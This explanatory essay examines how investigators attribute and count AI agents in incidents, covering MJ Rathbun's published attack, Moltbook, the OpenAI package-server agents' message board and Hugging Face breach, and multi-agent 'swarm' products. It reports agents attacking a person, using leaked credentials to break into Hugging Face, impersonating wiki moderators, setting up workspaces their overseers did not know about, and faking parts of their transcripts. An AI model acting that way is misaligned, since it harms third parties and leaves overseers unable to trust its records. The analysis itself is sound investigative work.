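An agent that obeys its operator may still be autonomous. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator sent it the message "respond how you want", and almost any response would comply with that.

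### Would it have happened anyway?

A better test is whether the agent would have done the same thing if the person had been absent or the prompt had been different.

In this test, "absent" should mean that the person launched the agent but did not send messages, make corrections or otherwise intervene afterwards. If it meant that the person never launched the agent, the answer would always be no. If the person approved every request without reading it, the test should remove the approval requirement too. Otherwise, it would credit the person with decisions they never really made. The different prompt should keep the same goal and change only the disputed part, because an agent with an entirely different task would do something else.

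Somebody with the right records could test whether a disputed instruction caused an agent's behavior by running the same model and harness in the same situation many times, with and without the instruction. Suppose the agent published an attack in 30 of 100 runs when its instructions included "Don't stand down", and in 2 of 100 when they didn't. The instruction would then explain most of the attacks, even though it doesn't mention attacks, and whoever wrote it would have helped cause them without choosing them. If the numbers were 30 and 28, the cause would more likely be the model's training or the rest of the prompt.

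A proper experiment would be hard to run on MJ Rathbun. The operator switched between models from several providers and didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added to the instructions, which the agent could edit. Without an experiment, investigators have to rely on records of what happened.

The prompts are the most important evidence, including standing files and every message sent during the run. Investigators need dated versions of any file the agent could change. Launch logs show what started each run. OpenClaw's transcripts, for example, distinguish heartbeats from scheduled jobs, so someone with access can tell whether a post followed a routine wake-up. Approval records should include what the person saw and how quickly they answered, because fifty approvals in one minute would suggest that nobody read the requests.

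Outsiders often have only the timing of an agent's activity to judge whether it acted autonomously. MJ Rathbun was active on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, day and night for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The timing makes it very unlikely that one person was typing everything, but the operator could have sent a single message at the crucial moment. Shambaugh similarly told the Casualty Actuarial Society that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of that time, though clearly not for all of it.

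Account ownership shows whom to ask about an action, but not who decided on it. Anthropic notes that anything a scheduled task does through a user's GitHub account appears under that user's name. A colleague could therefore see a code change under the user's name and not know that an agent made it. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, and for some time nobody knew who was behind them.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The Shamblog's evidence includes the operator's message, which has spelling errors and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and many other features of machine-written text. This difference makes it less likely that the operator wrote the attack by hand, but it doesn't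 help much in determining whether the operator asked for it. The private messages between the operator and the agent would help more, but Shambaugh had only the operator's description of them.

### How much freedom users give Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets to examine ordinary use of agents, most of which never cause an incident that anyone investigates. One dataset came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API, the interface for building products on Claude. The API data cover many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions and had to judge each one separately.

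Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the reason. Users may have come to trust the agent with harder jobs.

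People with around 750 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stopping it when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Approving each action is also the default, so some users may just have learned how to turn it off.

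Claude also prompted some of its own supervision by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic analysed, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation.

In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

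The figures for human involvement are upper limits. Claude did the classifying, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, Claude sometimes mistook human-written text that the agent was only analysing for human involvement. The figures could also omit some human involvement, since a customer's staff might review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

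The study defines autonomy informally as independence from "human direction and oversight", which combines what the person asked for with how closely they watched. Turn length doesn't measure either well. A user might write three pages of instructions and watch Claude follow them for 45 minutes, or write one vague sentence and accept whatever Claude produced in 45 seconds. Claude also scored the API calls for autonomy from 1 to 10. Routine system checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. A system check seems to involve fewer decisions than trading, so the score may partly reflect the absence of a person at launch.

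The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is normally there to answer, so they provide little evidence about agents that run on a schedule.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, with a Reddit-like layout. Within days, accounts were discussing their own consciousness, promoting a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many people thought the agents were acting on their own initiative.

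Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change the site's database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents for each. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had posted by 2 February. One person could register huge numbers of accounts with a simple script, so the ratio of 88 to 1 mainly shows how little a registration meant. Wiz also found that the site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI system, so a person could post by sending an ordinary web request.

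It is very hard to tell from a post alone whether the agent or its owner decided on it. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that for any post an agent might write freely, its owner could have given it a private instruction that would produce the same words at the same time. They allow one partial exception, when an agent reacts to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. The agent probably chose that reaction without an instruction, although its owner might have told it in advance to comment on that kind of news. The argument applies only to outsiders, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that access to the agents' instructions could resolve part of the problem.

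Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so Li expected scheduled agents to post at regular intervals and people to prompt their agents at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts four times at hourly intervals and again 13 hours later has the same average gap but scores well over 1. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

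By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous (1,510 accounts), 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. These percentages exclude most of the 55,932 accounts in the data, which had fewer than five posts. The Shamblog cites what seems to be the same result as an estimate that 54% of Moltbook *activity* came from "humans masquerading as bots". That is a much stronger claim, because Li's method doesn't measure the share of activity and prompting an agent is different from pretending to be one.

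Regular posting is evidence of a timer, but a timer can also publish text that a person wrote. Li's autonomous accounts made a median of 11.3 posts a day, while posting once every four hours would give six. Some accounts may have posted several times per visit, but that would have made the gaps between their posts uneven, so many probably ran on faster timers.

Irregular posting is not good evidence of a person either. At each wake-up, an agent decides whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that skips more than a quarter of its wake-ups would therefore tend to score above 0.5 and not be classed as autonomous, even with no human involved.

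A more serious problem comes from a security shutdown that took the site offline for about 44 hours. An agent might post every four hours, 12 times before the shutdown and 12 times after it. It would have 22 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a score above 1.4. Li would class this regular agent as human-influenced, because the method as described removes only gaps shorter than a second. Li also calculated scores for short periods after the site came back, which would exclude the shutdown, and these put the autonomous share at 47.9% and then 39.3%. Shorter periods can make accounts look more regular for other reasons, but the difference is large.

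Li had no accounts known to have been either prompted by their owners or left alone, so the shutdown was also the main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li took to mean that human-influenced agents returned first. But any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a very long gap in its record, which is likely to make its timing look irregular. Elsewhere, the paper states that scheduled agents returned before people did. It also reports that the site had reset every agent's access token, so the owners of scheduled agents would presumably have had to reconnect them by hand too.

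Li's dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the shutdown between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. A start at the same time on 1 February would make it about 44 hours and would fit better with Wiz's timeline, in which Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January. But Li also counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline under either start date. Li produced the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors.

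Li's study also covers only the beginning of Moltbook. Li thought the site had largely wound down by 6 February, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 2.36 million posts by 29 March, about ten times as many as Li studied. Meta bought the site on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). The archive shows somewhat more posting between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, probably because owners were starting their agents during the day. This is reasonable evidence that people influenced when agents posted, but not that they chose the content.

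*The Moltbook Illusion* is best known for its claim that people were behind most of the viral posts. Li traced six themes to the first account that mentioned each one, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous, judging by when it posted. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with accounts that posted irregularly. The manifestos against humanity began with an account in the middle group, between regular and irregular. They were about a seventh as common after the restart, which Li took as a sign that people had been keeping them going.

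References to "my human" also became almost four times rarer after the restart, a bigger drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. But Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. So a theme could fade this way whether it came from owners or from the site. Wiz found it easy to post as an agent, so people may well have prompted many of the viral posts, but the timing data can't show which ones.

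## How to count individual agents

The counts of Moltbook's registered agents, posting agents and human owners differ enormously, but all three could be right because they measure different things. Counts in incident reports can differ for the same reason, and the reports often don't specify what was counted.

The unit counted as one agent could be any of at least six things: the model, the run, the run together with its memory, the name an agent uses, the account it acts through, or the person or firm it acts for.

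### What each count is good for

Counting each model as one agent gives very small numbers. This count is useful to a developer deciding what to retrain or withdraw, since a fault in one run of a model is probably present in its other runs too. It is almost useless for measuring the scale of an incident. Only two models seem to have been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but reporting that two agents carried it out would give readers little idea of its size.

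Runs are a better unit for security work, because somebody can usually stop one run without stopping the others. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving identifiers to "instances", which are roughly equivalent to runs, such as one chat session with Claude 3. It compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people look up information about 747s in general.

A run is too small a unit for some purposes. The editors arguing with TomWikiAssist were dealing with one continuing participant, however many runs it went through. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) includes memory and interaction history in its definition of an agent instance, along with the software and the model.

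Readers of a public page can often see only names, which are enough for studying how a conversation appeared to its participants, including who seemed to be answering whom. Accounts matter to a website because it can block them, but an account is usually valid only on the site that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. An agent with accounts at a bank and an airline has two local identifiers, so adding the two customer lists together would count it twice.

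The person or firm is the natural unit to count when assigning responsibility. If one company launched every run, there is only one company to question, however many runs there were.

### What Chalmers thinks we talk to

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what is at the other end of a conversation with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise why he rejects the more obvious answers. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects the hardware because a server in New York may produce one reply and a server in Texas the next, while a single chip may be handling many conversations at once.

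A better candidate is the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. This is close to a run. But some products switch models mid-conversation, so Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of instances where each receives the conversation so far from the previous one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as calling this "roughly a 'memory' relation".

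Suppose a fast model answers a user's first question and a slower reasoning model answers the second. Chalmers would count one thread, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two virtual instances. They think virtual instances are the better candidates for minds because far more than text passes from one moment to the next within a single model. As the model reads, it stores internal vectors for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to process later tokens. A different model taking over the conversation gets the text but not these vectors. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B makes its prediction at token 101, it uses 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers to look back at 100 earlier positions, for a total of 64,000 separate links.

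Others would use finer or coarser divisions. Congdon points out that one could in principle change models at every token and probably still get a coherent answer, so he thinks that threads, if they exist at all, exist token by token. At the other extreme is what Beckmann and Butlin call the model-persona view. As *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains it, this view groups together all the activity, across conversations, in which a model has the same persona. A persona here is a character, such as a helpful assistant, not the name an agent signs. Thousands of runs could then belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this view preliminary.

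Investigators of an incident can use Chalmers's definition without settling which of these is a mind. It is useful to them because it requires the conversational history itself to pass from one instance to the next. An agent that gets only a page of notes from its predecessor would therefore seem to start a new thread.

### Counting by goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the question as lawyers and philosophers interested in liability. They imagine a user who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with several other companies' models, and one of the AIs gets into a defence contractor's network. Claude and its copies could be counted as one agent or 18.

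Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. *Thin* identity connects each action to a human who may be liable for it, much as banks must identify their customers, and doesn't require an exact count of agents. *Thick* identity divides AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that did the harm.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to things Betty did, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. By the same reasoning, the 18 Claudes are one agent if they all want the same result and don't care which of them achieves it.

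Counting agents by their goals makes sense in theory but is very hard to do. Two runs can behave alike while pursuing different goals, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. Goals can also overlap without being identical. On OpenAI's package server, each agent had its own test to pass, yet some gave up their chance of passing to get information for the others. One agent worried that this "forfeits our chance?" before agreeing to do it. It would have had no reason to hesitate if it shared all its goals with the group, and it would have refused if it cared only about its own test.

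Asking the agents how many of them there are wouldn't help much. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI system can coherently draw the boundary of its identity in many ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues have shown that framing a model's identity differently can change both its behaviour and its reports about itself. An agent that writes "we are a collective" may just be repeating something it has read.

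Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Any action carrying the company's digital certificate would legally be the company's, however many runs contributed to it. They expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because otherwise the managers could lose the company's money and computing power. This would give courts something definite to count, but it would not help with agents that act without a certificate, which would include every agent on the German wiki and the package server.

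### A worked example

Suppose a firm asks an agent to check the references on a wiki. The parent run starts four sub-agents, each with its own context. Two of the sub-agents post on the wiki, each signing with three different names. The other two only read, and the parent posts nothing. When the parent reaches its time limit, it writes up its notes and ends. The firm's software then starts a successor that reads the notes and carries on, also without posting. All the runs use the same model and the firm's single wiki account.

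| Unit | Count | How to get it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Every run uses the same one | Deciding what to retrain or withdraw |
| Run | 6 | The parent, four sub-agents and the successor | Security and most statistics |
| Run with its memory | 5 | The parent and its successor count as one | Following a long job |
| Name | 6 | Two sub-agents with three names each | Studying the conversation as readers saw it |
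| Account | 1 | All the posts go through it | Blocking access |
| Person or firm | 1 | The firm ordered the work | Responsibility |

The wiki has six names and the firm's launch records list six runs, but the match is a coincidence. Two runs used all six names between them, and the other four have no name on the wiki. Someone who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that each run had used one name.

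The choice of unit also affects rates. If one of the two posting sub-agents vandalises pages under all three of its names, half of the names on the wiki belong to a vandal, although only one run in six involved vandalism. At most five agents were working at once, because the parent ended before the successor started.

Sub-agents are fairly easy to count if someone records which agent created them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* gives each sub-agent its own identifier with a verifiable link to its parent. An investigator could then count a parent and its four sub-agents as five runs or as one family. Existing login systems often don't record this link. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an OAuth token, which lets a program act on a user's account, doesn't link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that created them. The paper also warns that people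 could steal agent IDs, so even a good identifier system would sometimes give the wrong count.

### Handovers and resets

Real handovers can be messier than the one in the example. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one from the package-server case. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, and OpenAI gave them access to the agents' transcripts.

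An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on 8 July. About ten hours later, a second agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], introduced itself and asked for the first agent's notes. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent posted a compressed file of its findings, and the second agent called the first "my predecessor" in its reasoning.

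But the predecessor was still running later the same day, testing a technique that other agents had announced on the board. OpenAI had started the successor as part of the same set of experiments; the predecessor hadn't launched it. So two runs were working at the same time, and they could have disagreed or done different things with the same notes. If sharing notes were enough to make them one agent, any other agent that decoded the file would be part of it too.

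The case for counting several runs as one agent is stronger for TomWikiAssist. When one of its runs ended, the next took over its files, accounts and unfinished work, and nothing else continued the earlier run. It seems reasonable to call a series of runs one persistent agent under those conditions, as long as the number of runs is available separately. Once two copies are running, there are two agents, even if they began with identical memories, and a security team has to stop both regardless of which is the original.

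Resets also raise the question of whether an agent is still the same one afterwards. OpenAI's agents worked in containers, a kind of sandbox, that sometimes reset, which could erase recent activity from an agent's transcript, so some agents started backing up their notes on the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. They count an agent as the same one before and after a reset, which is sensible if it resumes from an earlier point in the same context. If it had restarted the task with an empty context, it would be better to count a second run, because the first run could influence the second only through whatever it had left elsewhere.

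### Why names are a poor guide

The package-server agents often named themselves after their tasks. Many runs had the same task, so different agents could easily have similar names. For example, 23619B and 23619E were different agents that left messages in each other's inboxes, and there was also a 23619F.

Agents sometimes dropped the final letter of a name or changed its case. ARVO36861B sent KAM1196A a message that gives their names as ARVO36861 and KAM1196. Another agent's notes refer to 38148c as 38148C. A program that counts every distinct spelling would count some agents more than once, while one that ignores the final letters would count 23619B and 23619E as one.

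On 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another because of a mix-up over names. Some agents then began publishing a key under their name and signing their posts with a matching secret key, so that others could check that two messages came from a holder of the same secret key. At least 19 agents published keys, but by the end of that day they had signed only 429 of the more than 60,000 messages on the board. Signatures don't prove that only one run is using a name, since a run could give its secret key to another. A name can also stay in use after its run ends, because some agents left behind scripts that still posted to the board.

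These problems also affect the figure of about 3,700 self-chosen names on the German wiki, which could be higher or lower than the number of runs. Runs that read the wiki without writing to it left no names. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters, so any agent whose only posts were shorter and later deleted would have left no name either. The agents also impersonated the site's moderators, so some of the names weren't ones they had made up.

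Network addresses wouldn't give a reliable count of agents. The wiki agents used addresses belonging to Tor, Amazon's cloud service and the hosting company DigitalOcean. Tor sends traffic through a chain of other people's computers, so one run can appear at several addresses, and many unrelated users can appear at the same one. Hundreds of sandboxes can also share one address if they connect through a company's gateway.

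### From one agent to about 700

Early accounts of the Hugging Face breach attributed it to one agent. Wijk and colleagues later put the number at about 700, although no new agents had joined in the meantime. Their figure came from transcripts, which let them tell apart runs that could have looked identical from outside. The name on a Hugging Face account did not show which agent was using it, because one agent had found working credentials on the internet and posted them on the board for others to use.

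The figure of 700 is a count of runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments. To find those that had used the message board, it searched their transcripts for the board's location followed by "zz", the prefix the agents put on their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues combined these with an earlier, overlapping set to get about 1,300. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking online for exposed credentials. About 700 met this description. Some of them may never have broken into anything, and a stricter definition of taking part would give a lower number.

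Transcripts can reveal agents that read the board but never posted, which a list of names cannot. Investigators can also use them to check which agent wrote each message. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the source of each one. The agents found the exact action that posted each of 93 messages, and a likely author for nearly all the rest. From this, the researchers concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

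But a transcript count can miss agents if the set of transcripts is incomplete. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, and a similar check indicated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Counting participants at that stage could not have given a number close to 700.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also faked part of the record of what they did, apparently as small tests. This doesn't affect the number of transcripts, so the figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the board is fairly reliable. The figure of 700 is less reliable because it depends on what each transcript shows an agent doing, and on an AI classifier whose work Wijk and colleagues could only spot-check.

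## What makes a shared workspace

Agents have a shared workspace if there are at least two of them, they can all read and write the same medium, and what they do later depends on what it contains. An investigator can check each of these conditions separately. Counting the transcripts that mention a message board gives a good idea of how many agents used it, but doesn't establish that the board was a shared workspace, because that also depends on what the agents did with it.

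For the first condition, it is better to count a run and its memory as one agent. Otherwise, the notes a persistent agent leaves for its next run would create a shared workspace.

An agent belongs to a shared workspace if it has permission to read and write there, even if it never does. If four sub-agents are checking the references on a wiki and only two ever post, all four belong to the workspace as long as the other two could have posted. A page that one agent writes and the others can only read is closer to a set of instructions.

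The best way to test whether agents depend on a workspace's contents is to change the contents and see whether the agents behave differently. Suppose a wiki lists references that have already been checked. If an experimenter adds reference 12 to the list and the next agent skips it, the list affected that agent's work. If agents keep checking reference 12, the list only records work without affecting it. An investigator who can't run experiments can look in the transcripts for an agent that fetched the list and then skipped the references on it. Fetching alone isn't enough evidence, since a harness may load the page into every context and the model may ignore it. Dependence is also stronger if nearly all the agents reacted to the page than if only one in fifty did.

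Agents in a shared workspace don't need a common goal. Two trading agents that bid against each other on one list of offers, for example, share a workspace. By contrast, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, defines an AI organization as a group of agents collaborating toward a common goal. Agents that share a workspace also don't have to run at the same time, and one of them may be in charge of the rest.

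### Built and improvised workspaces

A company that builds a workspace for its agents decides which agents get access and uses prompts to tell them where it is and what to put there. The company also keeps the logs and can wipe the contents. Agents can also improvise a workspace by finding a medium made for another purpose and working out their own conventions for using it. The German wiki and the package server are the main examples. The owner of an improvised workspace may not know who its members are, and the company running the agents may not know that the workspace exists.

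A built workspace normally comes with a list of members and a design that sets out who should read what, although agents can ignore a board they are supposed to read. Investigators of an improvised workspace have to reconstruct the membership from posts and transcripts. They also have to allow for outsiders, because anyone can write on an open wiki. Some of what the agents read there may come from people, including people attempting a prompt injection.

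Some workspaces are partly built and partly improvised. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared directory but no predefined roles, leaving the agents to divide the work. Moltbook was also a mixed case, because its makers built it for agents but didn't control who joined.

### Post, match, act, update

Computer scientists were building shared workspaces for programs decades before language models. One of the best known was part of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. It interpreted spoken questions about computer science papers, using a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Speech is ambiguous at every level. Identifying a word often depends on understanding the sentence, and vice versa, so the system couldn't finish one stage of analysis before starting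 the next.

They divided the work among specialised programs called *knowledge sources*. One proposed syllables from the sound, another proposed words from the syllables, and others tried to join words into phrases. The knowledge sources didn't call one another. They all read and wrote hypotheses on a shared data structure, the *blackboard*, which had levels running from sound up to whole phrases. The system worked in a cycle:

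1. **Post.** A knowledge source writes a hypothesis on the blackboard, for instance that the word "by" occupies a certain stretch of the recording, with a score for how credible this is.
2. **Match.** Each knowledge source has a condition describing the changes it can use. The new word meets the condition of a knowledge source that extends words into phrases.
3. **Act.** Several knowledge sources may now be ready to run. A scheduler ranks them and runs the most promising one.
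4. **Update.** That knowledge source adds a hypothesis or changes a score, which may meet the condition of yet another.

The cycle continued until the system had a good enough interpretation of the whole sentence or ran out of time or memory. Because the scheduler decided which program acted next, Hearsay-II had both a shared medium and central control.

Linda, which David Gelernter developed at Yale in the 1980s, lets programs communicate without a scheduler of this kind. Its small set of operations acts on a *tuple space*, a common store of short ordered lists called tuples. `out` adds a tuple, `rd` copies a tuple that matches a pattern, and `in` retrieves a matching tuple and removes it from the store. If no tuple matches, the program waits until one does.

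Suppose a program posts ("check", 12) and ("check", 13), meaning that references 12 and 13 need checking. A worker requests any tuple that begins with "check" and receives ("check", 12). It checks the reference and posts ("broken", 12), which a repair program has been waiting for. Taking a tuple is a single indivisible step, so two workers can never both receive reference 12. This also lets workers keep a running total safely. One worker takes ("done", 40) and posts ("done", 41), and any other worker updating the total has to wait until the new tuple is posted. The programs don't need one another's names, and a tuple can remain available after the program that posted it has ended.

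A plain wiki page has no equivalent of the `in` operation, so two agents can both see that reference 12 is unclaimed and start work on it. Agents can write their names beside the items they want and reread the page before starting, but this works only if the others do the same.

Language-model agents go through a similar cycle, except that the matching happens inside the model. The harness puts the page into the context, and the model determines whether anything there is relevant. This is more flexible than a fixed pattern, since an agent can respond to a note that no programmer anticipated. It is also harder to verify, because a language model has no readable equivalent of the Linda code that specifies exactly which tuples a program responds to.

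### Products named "swarm"

Several companies sell or give away software for running groups of agents under the name "swarm". The products work quite differently.

OpenAI released the Swarm library in 2024 as sample code for *Orchestrating Agents* (2024), its tutorial on passing a conversation from one agent to another. In Swarm, an agent is a set of instructions with functions it can call. According to the library's documentation, as mirrored on ecosyste.ms, only the active agent's instructions are present at any time. If a customer asks a sales agent for a refund, the sales agent can call a function that returns the refund agent. The software then swaps in the refund agent's instructions and keeps the chat history. The documentation warns against thinking of an agent as "someone who does X", because it may be just one step in a workflow. If agents are counted by runs, a Swarm conversation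 could well be a single agent whose instructions change partway through. OpenAI has since replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this kind of handoff with an arrangement in which a manager calls on specialists but keeps control of the reply.

Kimi's agent swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, is closer to the manager arrangement. An orchestrator divides a job and creates as many as 100 sub-agents to work on the parts in parallel. The sub-agents return their results to the orchestrator and don't communicate with one another. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator to delegate.

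Anthropic's Claude Code offers both arrangements. Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that ordinary subagents report only to the agent that called them. In an "agent team", a lead creates the team, and the members share a task list and message one another through a mailbox. The list records which tasks depend on others and unblocks a task once the tasks it depends on are finished, much like the match step on a blackboard.

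Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command in its coding product, Antigravity, that starts a group of named agents. The agents split up a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board. A verifier checks their work.

| Product | Who assigns the work | Do the agents address one another? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Swarm library | A developer writes the roles, and the active agent chooses its successor | No, the successor receives the conversation so far |
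| Kimi's agent swarm | An orchestrator | No, the sub-agents report to the orchestrator |
| Claude Code agent teams | A lead, with a task list that the members share | Yes, by direct message |
| Antigravity's /swarm | The user sets the task, and the agents split it | Yes, on a shared board |

The agent teams and /swarm have everything a shared workspace needs, provided that the agents act on what they read. Kimi's design doesn't require a shared workspace, because a sub-agent can do its whole job without seeing anything from another sub-agent. The name "swarm" therefore doesn't indicate whether a product has a shared workspace. It would also be hard for a product with a lead or an orchestrator to meet the strict definition of a swarm.

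### Are these really multi-agent systems?

Some researchers would object to calling many of these products multi-agent systems. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of the work on language-model agents uses the term without the ideas behind it, and that many of the newer systems lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Its co-authors include Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, whose definitions of agents and autonomy date from the 1990s.

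La Malfa and colleagues base their complaint about social interaction on Wooldridge's view that an intelligent agent must be able to work with or against others. This means understanding another agent's goals, negotiating with it and sometimes enlisting its help. Developers mostly train language models individually to answer a user. When several models cooperate, it is usually because a prompt gave them roles or an orchestrator passed one model's output to the next. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey in which problems between agents, such as poor coordination, caused 37% of failures.

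The survey defines a structured environment as one that has its own state and rules and doesn't require every participant to be a language model. In most of the roughly 110 papers it classifies, the environment consists of text. Text takes a lot of storage and is easy to misread. "A car is coming" may be a plain statement, a warning or an order to move. An agent that reads "reference 12 is broken" on a wiki can't be sure whether it is supposed to fix the reference. Programmers using Linda could avoid this ambiguity by using different tuples for reports and requests.

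They also object that the agents tend to take turns or work side by side, while a real multi-agent system has to handle messages that arrive when an agent is busy. They found only 22 papers that explicitly dealt with this, and they mention for comparison a reading list of over 1,400 papers.

La Malfa and colleagues themselves set out the engineers' reply that none of this is necessary. Agents with their own contexts can exchange messages in ordinary language, and an orchestrator or a workflow written by people can coordinate them. Most practical jobs don't need an open environment with unfamiliar agents. On this view, a planner that sends a specification to a programmer agent is a multi-agent system because it does what people want from one, and special training in social behaviour would be an optional improvement.

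Part of this criticism concerns whether the software works, which doesn't settle what to call it. Some of it has also become dated since 2025. Magelab, a program researchers released in November 2026 for running teams of agents, gives each agent a queue of incoming tasks and messages and wakes idle agents when something arrives. Moonshot has also taken a step towards training models to work in groups, though only for the orchestrator, the agent in charge.

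Requiring social training seems too strict a test for a shared workspace, because it concerns where an agent's abilities came from. If an agent reads another's note and changes its plan, the note influenced it, whether or not anyone trained it to cooperate. The point about scripted cooperation is more useful. Suppose a prompt orders every agent to read a board and answer each message. The board is a shared workspace because the agents' actions depend on it, but the agents don't choose their partners independently of the prompt's writer. Saying that they decided to cooperate would wrongly credit them with the writer's decision.

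### Copies that vote

Majority voting is a good test of both positions. Suppose 11 copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question separately, and a program returns the more common answer. If each copy has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. In practice the improvement is usually smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 11 always gave the same answer, voting would be no better than asking one.

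La Malfa and colleagues consider this mere aggregation, and they complain that several supposed multi-agent systems amount to little more. The engineers' position is less clear. The copies have separate contexts, and each sends a message to the program that counts the votes. If that is enough, a thousand strangers who fill in the same survey are also working together. A more sensible version would also require agents to receive something from one another, which would rule out voting. Voting also fails the conditions for a shared workspace, because no copy can read the other votes and so no copy's answer can depend on them.

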